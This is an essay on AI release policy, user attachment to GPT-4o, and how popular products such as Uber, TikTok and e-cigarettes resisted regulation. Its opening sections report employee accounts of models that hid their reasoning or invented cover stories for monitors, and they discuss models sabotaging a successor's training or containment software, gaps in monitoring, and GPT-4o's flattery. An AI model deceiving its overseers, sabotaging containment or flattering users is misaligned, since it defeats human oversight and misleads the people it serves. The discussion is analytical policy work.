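The dispute changed direction on 24 November 2026, when the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

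Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are, and the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic's spokesperson accepted an important part of the argument, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one compromise under discussion, which would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

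In response to the article, Representative Greg Casar urged fellow Democrats to prioritize oversight of AI laboratories, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year, IBTimes UK reports. They were reacting to models that hardly anyone outside the companies had used. This weakens OpenAI's old argument that lawmakers need public releases to understand AI, although in this case the lawmakers depended on employees willing to talk.

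Brinton published his proposal the same day. It would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He thinks the gap between internal and public models hides what is happening and makes the race between developers worse. He admits that the rule alone would not be enough to control the speed of AI development.

A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a more detailed version. Amodei had suggested a legal waiting period before a company could use a new model to develop a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require the company to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days during that wait. He would have companies build filters and monitoring before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

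Patel expects the gap to grow unless governments intervene. If progress speeds up, a model that is three months old will be further behind than it would be today. Public release also takes work that a company's own researchers don't need, such as building interfaces, consulting lawyers and training the model to make slides. Releasing a model that replaces many workers could provoke a backlash, while using it privately might not. A company that expects to make far more money from superintelligence than from current products would have little reason to do the extra work or risk the backlash.

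His safety argument is that a company must solve every problem of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. He is clearly right about some problems. A model that deceives the people monitoring it, as Mills's sources describe, is at least as dangerous in a laboratory as in public use, because in the laboratory it might tamper with the next model's training data or weaken the software meant to contain it.

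Misuse is a different problem, because a model that does exactly what its user asks would be a reliable assistant for a trusted researcher but dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. A company could sensibly use such a model itself while keeping it from the public. Anthropic appears to be in a similar position, because Tech Trenches reports that the company is delaying the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Patel replies that a company whose monitors can't catch someone making a bioweapon shouldn't trust them to catch rogue agents. But spotting a question about pathogens is a different task from spotting sabotage in computer code, and monitors could do well at one and badly at the other.

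Public release can miss failures too. A model that behaves well with the public could still be unsafe as an AI researcher, because ordinary users never give it the chance to alter its successor. Patel's proposal would even allow the public version to refuse to do frontier research, and it would let Anthropic use Mythos internally as long as Fable, the public counterpart, was available. Ninety days of public use might reveal dishonesty or poor judgement in general, but it would provide almost no direct evidence about the behaviour that worries Patel most.

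The length of the trial also matters. A 90-day rule would have caught ChatGPT's flattery, but could easily have missed the delusions and suicidal crises that built up over months. The rule would also give companies a new reason to hurry, because every week spent improving a model's safeguards would delay the start of the 90 days, and therefore the next model. Unless a regulator set a minimum standard for release, the rule could encourage the careless launches that critics of early release fear.

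Public release would also help competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. Holding models back gives competitors less to copy. Patel suggests that public models refuse to do AI research, but developers could still train on a strong model's answers to other questions. But ChinaTalk notes that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, while a rule on internal use might.

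Patel and Brinton's argument for transparency is stronger. If the public had the same models as the companies, outsiders could at least see how capable they were. Public access wouldn't be enough to show whether those models could safely do AI research, because somebody independent would have to watch them do it. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest example so far. It took 11 weeks, so a similar assessment could fit inside Patel's 90 days, provided the company let the evaluators publish what they found.

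## How do people come to depend on an AI product?

Patel's 90-day public trial would give outsiders time to study a new model, but it would also give users time to build habits around it. The claim that early release makes AI harder to regulate starts with those habits. The best-documented case so far of users defending an AI product is GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within five days after users protested, and removed it again six months later despite another protest.

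### From using a chatbot to defending it

Frequent use of an AI product becomes instrumental dependence when switching would take a lot of time or money, or make the person's work noticeably worse. A student who uses ChatGPT every day, but only to check spelling, would lose very little if it disappeared, because they could move to a competitor's chatbot in a minute.

People can depend on a model instrumentally without feeling affection for it or even knowing they use it. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a trade blog post by Digital Matters, warned website owners that their plug-ins might run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o that OpenAI plans to withdraw from its API in January 2027. An owner who needs that warning doesn't know they depend on the model, so they are unlikely to grieve for it.

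Users are relationally attached to a product if losing it would hurt them emotionally. This attachment can develop without any practical need. For example, a person whose job never involves AI may still talk to a chatbot every evening. Attachment is also different from political support, which means being willing to sign petitions, write to officials or vote to keep a product available. An attached user may be too embarrassed to do any of that, and someone who rarely uses chatbots may oppose a ban on principle.

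People can use ChatGPT heavily without showing much emotional attachment to it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, part of OpenAI's research with MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as expressing affection or seeking support. They looked closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of these users, most of the cues appeared very rarely, often in less than 1 percent of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

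The researchers also followed heavy users over time. Most showed about as many emotional cues as before or fewer, but a small group showed more. In their voluntary survey, only a minority of heavy users and a minority of other voice users called ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so, and were slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality.

### Habits, stored history and work

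People who use one model for months learn what it does well and how to phrase requests to it. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University found many descriptions of this in posts protesting the removal of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a creative professional who called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Some of this skill is useful with any chatbot, but instructions tuned to one model's quirks may work badly with the next.

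Stored history also makes a chatbot harder to leave. Users don't have to explain their projects, family and preferences again to a chatbot that remembers them, while a competitor starts with none of that information. Yiwen Wu, an independent researcher, studied a much larger set of protest posts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a shared history, and 63 percent of those also mentioned trust or an emotional bond. The same stored history can therefore make a chatbot both more useful and harder to part with.

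At work, an organisation can come to depend on an AI product, just as its staff can. A company that builds a model into its software has to find every place the software calls it, choose a replacement and test it. Developers plan for this when they sell access through an API. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of retired models in open-source software, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and Anthropic at least 60 days. ChatGPT's users had no notice of model removals in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Wu points out that large organisations can also protect themselves with contracts and technical staff, which individuals usually can't.

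People may also lose skills that they stop practising. A translator who only corrects a model's drafts for three years might find it hard to go back to translating from scratch, and restoring access to an older tool would not help. Dependence could therefore grow even if the product never improved. Neither the studies of GPT-4o's users nor the research by OpenAI and MIT tested for skill loss, so they don't show how common it is.

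### Bonds with a particular model

Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain close human relationships, offers a possible reason some users become so upset. People turn to an attachment figure for comfort, draw confidence from it, and feel distress when they lose it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies the theory to chatbots and argues that AI companions also prompt users to look after the AI, which most other objects of attachment do not. That could help explain why protesters begged OpenAI not to "kill" GPT-4o, as if they were defending someone else as well as their own interests.

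*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how a user's bond with a chatbot can reinforce itself: users who feel that the chatbot doesn't judge them tell it more about themselves, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested whether a model's behavior affects how people come to depend on it. Researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, then had people talk to the different versions over a month. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This measure of separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Attachment was strongest with versions that sought a relationship moderately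 rather than intensely.

Because the researchers controlled the model's behaviour, the differences between versions are fairly good evidence that design affects attachment. But feeling sad at the end of a chat is much milder than grieving for a model that has been permanently withdrawn.

Users' attachment to a model may not transfer to its successor. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer said that a model's personality changes with every training run, partly at random. If so, OpenAI could make a new model warm and friendly but could not recreate GPT-4o's personality, so the only way to preserve it would be to keep running the original model.

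### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The 981 people who finished were spread across the nine resulting groups, with about 109 in each.

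The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported small benefits from the voice modes at low levels of use. The revised version found no significant effects from the assigned conditions, only that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes.

The March version gives the size of that relationship, after adjusting for each person's starting point, age and sex:

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily use |
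|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

The paper's graphs show daily use in minutes. If its coefficients also use minutes, a participant who used ChatGPT ten minutes a day more than another would typically score 0.3 points higher on loneliness and one point higher on dependence. Few participants differed by that much, since average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was 27.7.

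The relationship was clearest for dependence. The trial can't show that heavy use caused dependence, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not the number of minutes. It also can't show what a month of ordinary use does, because it had no group that used no chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but saw other people less, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

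Outside the trial, serious emotional reliance on AI appears uncommon but not negligible. In a British survey of 750 people, nearly 1 in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and 1 in 50 had chosen an AI companion's company over a real person's, according to the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025). The second figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 15 people.

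### The removal of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and, during the demonstration, asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. That day it also withdrew GPT-4o and removed the menu that let people choose between models.

Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman gave in after five days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

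The protesters therefore delayed the removal of a model that OpenAI itself considered worse for users' emotional health. The company had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, which had the flattery problem and was at the centre of the later lawsuits. GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. OpenAI retreated from a safer default because users objected, which is close to what one would expect if the political claim were true, although no regulator was involved.

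### Who protested, and why

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag, made by 381 accounts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 13 percent showed instrumental dependence and 27 percent showed relational attachment. Both appeared in 93 posts, compared with about 52 expected if the two were unrelated. People who relied on GPT-4o for work therefore seem to have been more likely than others to express affection for it. But accounts averaged nearly four posts each, so a few very active ones could also have produced that pattern.

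More than half the posts fitted none of Lai's categories, which included dependence, loss of choice and complaints about performance. Many posts in a hashtag campaign are slogans or repeated appeals, which reveal little about why someone joined.

Lai thinks dependence became collective protest because OpenAI had taken away people's choice. She used lists of words and phrases to identify posts about losing a choice and posts that demanded rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also demanded rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. The share was 51.6 percent among posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

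This fits the theory that people resist more strongly when someone openly restricts their freedom. But "you took away my choice" and "I have a right to choose" are very similar complaints, so it isn't surprising that they appear together, even though Lai kept the word lists separate. She describes the result as an association and does not claim to show what started the protest.

She also suggests why so few protesters talked about switching to a competitor. Some believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believes this can't take the companion elsewhere, so protest is the only way to keep it. Wu's results are consistent with this, since only 2.3 percent of the posts she could interpret were mainly about alternatives. But people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting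 under #Keep4o.

Wu's collection contains 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. About a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason, so some protesters supported GPT-4o in their posts without claiming to depend on it.

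A language model, GPT-4o mini, did the sorting, and Wu has not finished checking its reliability. The rough order of the reasons is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Neither collection is representative of ChatGPT's users in general. ChatGPT had roughly 1.8 million weekly users for every account in Lai's sample. People who didn't care about GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag, and people who grieved in private don't appear either. The posts are useful for learning what forms dependence takes, but not for estimating how many people experience it.

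### Does attachment leave less time for safety changes?

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito (2025) drew a conclusion about governance from a much smaller sample of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. He found attachment in 78 percent of the 74 Japanese posts and 38 percent of the 76 English ones. He sorted the posts himself with help from GPT-5, which agreed with him on 82 percent of them.

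He argues that people's attachment to a model closes a "governance window". A developer or regulator can change a model fairly easily before people bond with it, but afterwards people experience even a safety improvement as the loss of a companion. He recommends measuring attachment early, introducing changes gradually and keeping the old model available for a short time.

The argument is plausible, but Naito's data can't test it. He collected reactions to a single event over two days, so he could not observe whether attachment grew or whether resistance grew with it. He also searched for people reacting to the loss of GPT-4o, so the 78 percent describes those who posted, not Japanese users as a whole. He did not study whether any company or official abandoned a safety measure.

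Wu's data come closer to a test. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that its rerouting of sensitive conversations applied even to users who had chosen GPT-4o. In about 21 percent of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, including this rerouting and other safety mechanisms. So some users were campaigning against protections meant for people in distress. But in late October OpenAI still presented the rerouting as a safety improvement, so a month of complaints had not made it drop the policy.

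### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent makes the group that chose GPT-4o look smaller than it was. Clubic calculated that 0.1 percent of 800 million users is 800,000 people. The true number may be lower, because the 800 million figure is weekly and OpenAI's percentage is daily. But only paying subscribers, a minority of users, could choose GPT-4o. If about one user in twelve paid, as OpenAI's figures for September 2026 suggest, the share among paying users would have been about 1.2 percent.

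OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from users. Posting under #Keep4o peaked around the retirement, and a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Users in China, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which summarises a Wired report.

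Most people who still chose GPT-4o probably never joined the campaign. If there were 800,000 of them, the petition's signatures amount to 2.5 percent of that number and the accounts in Wu's collection to less than 1 percent. The campaigners also mostly pressed OpenAI, so a legislator might hardly have noticed the protest. The two most common demands in Wu's collection were for the company to account for its decisions and to restore or maintain access.

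The campaign to save GPT-4o has continued. In October a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). If it did, the company could never withdraw the behaviour that the lawsuits blame for several deaths. In November users were mourning again, this time for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had set a date to retire it (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

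The retirement of GPT-4o shows that a company can remove a product that a small, attached group defends, even if their attachment delays the removal. But OpenAI had favourable conditions. It had already moved most people to newer models, the remaining users had had six months to adjust, and the lawsuits gave it a reason to remove the model. Everyone who lost GPT-4o could still use ChatGPT.

A government that wanted to withdraw ChatGPT itself would have none of these advantages. The withdrawal would affect people who never cared which model they were using but had built their working day around having one. These people had no reason to join #Keep4o, so the protest is weak evidence of how they would react.

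## Did large user bases protect earlier products from regulation?

In the United States, ridesharing, TikTok and e-cigarettes each had millions of users when governments tried to restrict them. All three stayed available, but none escaped regulation. Some states that legalized ridesharing also imposed safety rules that Uber had opposed. Congress passed a law against TikTok despite a flood of calls from its users, and the president then declined to enforce it for a year. E-cigarettes stayed on sale for years without the authorization that the law required. Popularity seems to have helped these products most when an official would have had to take them away from existing users, and much less when legislators were only setting conditions.

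### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing it has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects become visible only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and make it part of economic and social life.

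The two halves of this dilemma correspond roughly to the claims that early public release teaches people about AI and that it makes AI harder to regulate. Early release speeds up both processes, and society gains if the learning comes first and somebody acts on it in time.

Users who would miss a product are only one reason why late control is expensive. Factories, jobs, investors and other companies' equipment can also make a technology hard to change, even if its users aren't attached to it. The dilemma also describes a tendency, and control that is expensive and slow is still possible. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more often than they engage closely with Collingridge's work. The dilemma is better treated as a hypothesis and checked against what happened to particular products.

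### Companies that plan to change the law

Some companies have seen an opportunity in the difficulty of regulating a product once it is widely used. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines its title term as going into a business with changing the law as a major part of the plan. Most corporate lobbying defends a business that is already legal and profitable, but Uber entered cities where taxi rules made the legality of its service doubtful at best, and it needed those rules to change or go unenforced.

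The two law professors describe three tactics that such companies add to ordinary lobbying:

- **Operating in legal gray areas.** The company starts selling before it has permission and argues that the old rules never had its technology in mind. Uber reportedly ignored an order from San Francisco's transit regulators to stop. In Paris it kept its UberPop service running after a new law had made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines.
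- **Growing "too big to ban".** The company puts growth ahead of profit so that it has a large following before officials can react. Uber at one point cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to its drivers, in effect paying part of each passenger's fare.
- **Mobilizing users.** When officials do act, the company asks its customers to complain. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and led to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan, at least for the time being.

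Yishan Wong, a Silicon Valley investor, explained the logic of the first two tactics in a comment on Airbnb, the home-rental company. He expected Airbnb to become established around the world before officials could debate, pass and enforce new rules. By then, he thought, most of the public would be on its side.

Barry and Pollman point out that if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce a law against a company, the company is as well off as if the legislature had repealed it. In Virginia, the motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber hired a team of lobbyists and sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, who received hundreds of angry emails. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, even though the law had not changed.

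These tactics work better if a company can add users cheaply, reach them directly and appeal both to wealthy people, whose preferences seem to carry more weight in American politics, and to people with sympathetic stories, such as a driver who couldn't otherwise pay the mortgage. Severe penalties discourage the approach. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, so mobile payment companies have been more careful. City and state governments are also easier to influence than the national one, because a political campaign costs less there and a company can choose where to fight first.

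Judges are harder for a product's users to influence than politicians are. Napster, a program for sharing music files, became more popular when the recording industry sued it for copyright infringement, but it lost in federal court and went bankrupt. Its users could not help much because the music companies could sue without waiting for an official to act.

These examples show that companies have used the tactics and sometimes won afterward. They don't show how often the tactics work, since Barry and Pollman chose well-known cases to illustrate a theory. They also can't separate the effect of Uber's users from that of its lobbyists, because in places like Virginia both were active in the same week.

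### What happened when Uber called on its users

*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing all 50 US states from 2012 to 2019. Uber and Lyft, which together had about 90 percent of the ridesharing market, faced 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. The companies asked state legislatures for laws that would override local rules. They wanted both legal status and light regulation, and Uber called stronger safety measures "onerous".

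For each state and year, the researchers recorded whether the companies had asked users to sign a petition to the state government in favor of legalization. Uber was behind all of these campaigns. The researchers measured lobbying by the companies' share of all the lobbyists registered in the state. They then looked at two outcomes. One was whether the state had passed a law allowing ridesharing. The other was how many of four rules it had adopted to protect passengers:

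- more insurance than the industry had accepted in a compromise with insurers in 2015;
- fingerprint checks for drivers;
- an extra commercial license;
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party.

The table gives the main results, adjusted for factors including taxi companies' protests and lobbying, local bans, party control, income and what neighboring states had done. A standard deviation measures how much lobbying typically varied across states and years.

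| | Chance of legalization | Number of passenger-protection rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company mobilized users | More than four times as high | More than 75% higher |
| Lobbying increased by one standard deviation | Almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

Mobilizing users therefore went with something Uber wanted and something it didn't. Lobbying went with both of the outcomes it wanted.

The fourfold figure is about when states legalized ridesharing. By 2019 it was legal in 49 states, so the campaigns can't have made much difference to whether a state eventually legalized it. The figure comes from a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event is at a given moment if it hasn't happened yet. A standard Cox model would drop states once they had legalized ridesharing, but this analysis appears to keep them, since it uses all 400 combinations of state and year. The direction of the result is probably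 more trustworthy than the exact multiple.

The 75 percent figure amounts to only about 0.6 of a rule per state. Of the 49 states, 14 required outside inspections, 10 required extra insurance, 10 required an extra license and 5 required fingerprinting, an average of about 0.8 rules per state. Stricter regulation of this kind raised the companies' costs and made it harder to recruit drivers, but Uber stayed in business.

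### Why the study stops short of cause and effect

Companies choose deliberately where to mobilize their users, and Uber may have done so where legislators were already planning strict rules. In that case, petitions and strict rules would appear together even if the petitions had no effect.

Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, which is something that predicts where a company will mobilize its users but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. They used protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb expanded at about the same time as Uber and in similar cities, but it fought over different bills before different committees. The researchers first used the Airbnb protests, along with the other factors, to predict where ridesharing companies would mobilize their users. They then added the part of the companies' behavior that this prediction couldn't explain to the main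 model as a separate variable, to absorb hidden local conditions that might have influenced both Uber's decision and the legislature's.

The correction works only if Airbnb protests had no other link to ridesharing law. That is doubtful, because a legislature that distrusts technology companies might both provoke protests by Airbnb hosts and regulate Uber strictly. The researchers acknowledge that the two industries' results may be connected, so they make no causal claims. They also did not use an instrument for lobbying. Uber may have hired more lobbyists in states where it already expected a friendly reception, which would make lobbying look more effective than it was.

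They also tested whether the number of signatures mattered. It had no detectable effect on legalization or strictness, while whether a campaign had taken place remained a strong predictor. This counts against the idea that political protection grows with the number of users. But the signature counts were poor, because the petition sites had closed and the researchers had to rely on archived copies and on news reports that gave figures such as "more than 10,000".

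### How a campaign for Uber could produce stricter rules

The most likely explanation is that passengers and companies both wanted ridesharing to be legal but otherwise wanted different things. In a 2016 survey, 76 percent of users considered insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates essential to safety. A legislator who wanted to please these voters could both legalize Uber and regulate it.

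Wen and colleagues looked for evidence of four ways in which mobilization might have led to stricter rules:

- **Attention.** A campaign reminds legislators that voters are watching. Mobilization had a stronger association with both legalization and strict rules where the parties' seats were close in number, as one would expect if nervous legislators were trying to please users.
- **Publicity.** A campaign attracts reporters, who also write about assaults and crashes. Where there had been more news about safety in the previous year, mobilization did less for legalization and went with stricter rules.
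- **Compromise.** A company in a weak position might accept strict rules as the price of legal status. The evidence counted against this, because mobilization also predicted stricter rules that states passed after legalization.
- **Users going off message.** About 54 percent of the campaigns let people edit the message to their legislator. Only these campaigns had a significant association with stricter rules, although both kinds went with legalization.

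The researchers couldn't confirm the last explanation because they couldn't read the messages to see whether anyone asked for stricter rules. The estimates for the two kinds of campaign are also uncertain enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. The evidence on attention and publicity is somewhat better, though it too consists of correlations among 50 states.

Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then declined sharply, but the company kept hiring lobbyists. The researchers suggest that Uber may have learned that involving its users had drawbacks. A simpler explanation is that more states had legalized ridesharing, so there was less to petition for.

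### TikTok: a law that passed and then waited

TikTok asked its users to lobby against a bill in 2024, but a version of it still became law. In March of that year, a House of Representatives committee took up a bill that would bar the app from American app stores and hosting services unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok, which claimed 170 million American users, sent them a message urging them to call their representatives. Calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. The committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 on 7 March, and the House passed it by 352 to 65 six days later. A revised version became law on 24 April as part of a foreign aid package.

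The campaign may even have helped the bill's supporters. Wen and colleagues quote a BBC report from that month saying that the effort appeared to be backfiring, because callers often did not clearly know whom they were calling or why. Some of the bill's supporters said the calls illustrated their fear that a company under a foreign government's influence could direct the political activity of millions of Americans. But the bill had sponsors from both parties before the calls began, and it might well have passed by a similar margin without the campaign.

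TikTok's size also counted against it in court. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, citing the app's scale as one of the reasons that justified singling it out. An app store that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 per user, so the maximum penalty grew with the number of users.

The law took effect on 19 January, but nobody enforced it. The next day, his first back in office, President Trump ordered the attorney general to take no action for 75 days. In the executive order, he said he wanted time to find a solution while avoiding the abrupt shutdown of a platform used by millions of Americans. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. Trump renewed his order several times, and the delay lasted until January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the American business. ByteDance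 kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

The TikTok case is close to the best kind of evidence for the political claim, because an official cited the effect on existing users as a reason for not applying a rule. But it is hard to say how much that reason mattered. Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to save TikTok and later credited the app with helping him win young voters. He was also negotiating with China over trade. A politician who wants users' votes may protect a product even if those users could easily do without it.

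Congress largely got the change of ownership it had demanded, about a year late, and users kept the app throughout. The threat of a ban was probably the main reason ByteDance gave up majority ownership of TikTok's American business, which it had said it would not do.

### E-cigarettes: years on sale without authorization

E-cigarettes are a clearer case of officials worrying about people who depended on a product, because many users were addicted to nicotine. A 2009 law requires companies to get authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in a rule that took effect on 8 August 2016, when shops across the country were already selling them.

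A company needed FDA authorization to launch a new e-cigarette after that date, but products already on sale could stay there for up to two years while their makers prepared applications. In 2017 the FDA postponed the application deadline for e-cigarettes until August 2022 and said products could remain on sale while it reviewed them.

The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month then rose from about 12 percent in 2017 to more than 27 percent in 2019, according to the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey. Pediatricians and health groups sued the FDA over the delay. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers and gave manufacturers ten months to apply. The deadline was later extended to September 2020 because of the pandemic.

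During the case, Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco center, warned the court that removing e-cigarettes too abruptly might lead former smokers addicted to nicotine to go back to cigarettes. The FDA was citing users' dependence as a reason to go slowly, much as the political claim predicts. But this was also a serious argument about health, since cigarettes are more dangerous. Withdrawing a product that people rely on can do harm, so dependence can make officials hesitate for good reasons as well as bad ones.

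The size of the market also made the rule harder to apply. Companies submitted applications for more than six million products, many of them slight variations in flavor or strength. The FDA rejected most of them and didn't authorize its first e-cigarette, a Vuse device, until October 2021, more than five years after the rule took effect. The agency ordered Juul's products off the market in June 2022, but a court suspended the order the next day. The FDA withdrew the order in 2024 and authorized the products in July 2025.

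Juul's history shows that a cut-off date can matter more than popularity. Juul launched in 2015 and was still a fairly small brand at the cut-off, but within about two years it dominated the market. Most of its users came after the cut-off, so the size of its user base can't explain why it qualified for the delay. An exemption for products already on sale lets companies that launch before the deadline grow while later competitors wait for permission.

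Restrictions short of removal were more successful. In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, from 18 to 21. The following month the FDA announced that it would act against most flavored cartridges, but not menthol ones, disposable devices or liquids for refillable devices. The Trump administration had announced a broader plan in September 2019 to remove nearly all flavored e-cigarettes, and vapers then protested under the slogan "We Vape, We Vote". Vape shops and manufacturers also lobbied against that plan, so the protesters were not solely responsible for the narrower policy.

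### Bans, conditions and enforcement

In these cases, popularity had its clearest effect on enforcement. Virginia's transportation secretary, President Trump and the FDA each allowed a product to stay available even though the law, as written or as regulators had read it, prohibited it. In two of the three cases, officials openly cited the consequences for existing users as a reason.

A ban with a distant deadline is politically easier to pass than to enforce, because users lose nothing when legislators vote for it. Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, which put the deadline after the next election. The official who enforces the ban has to decide when users lose the product, and they know whom to blame.

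Popularity was less reliable protection against the passage of a ban. TikTok had 170 million users and still lost the vote in Congress by a wide margin. Ridesharing became legal almost everywhere, but the companies also had many lobbyists and offered a service that many people plainly preferred to taxis. The users' campaigns may only have sped up legalization.

The evidence that popularity weakens the conditions regulators place on a product is even poorer. States added protections for Uber's passengers, and Congress raised the minimum age for buying e-cigarettes while leaving them on sale. Most users can keep using a product under conditions like these, and some of the rules are for their benefit, so they have less reason to object. Conditions that remove something users like, such as a flavor, are the main exception and can meet the same resistance as a ban.

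Three American products are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember these fights because they were unusual. A popular product that officials restricted without much trouble would be less likely to become a case study, so the remembered cases probably make popularity look like better protection against regulation than it is.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI chatbots fit Barry and Pollman's description of a business that can mobilize its users. A developer can add users quickly and message them inside the product, and it often knows a good deal about them. But people can switch between rival chatbots fairly easily. If a regulator restricted one model, most of its users could move to another, just as people who lost GPT-4o could go on using ChatGPT. A rule that covered every chatbot would remove that option, so it would be more like a ban on ridesharing than a ban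 on Uber alone.

Another difference is that Uber had to change or outlast existing rules, whereas much of the dispute over AI concerns rules that legislators haven't yet passed. Barry and Pollman cite research showing that American policy is hard to change in any direction. That difficulty worked against Uber, but it would help an AI company that wanted no new law, even if its users never contacted a legislator.

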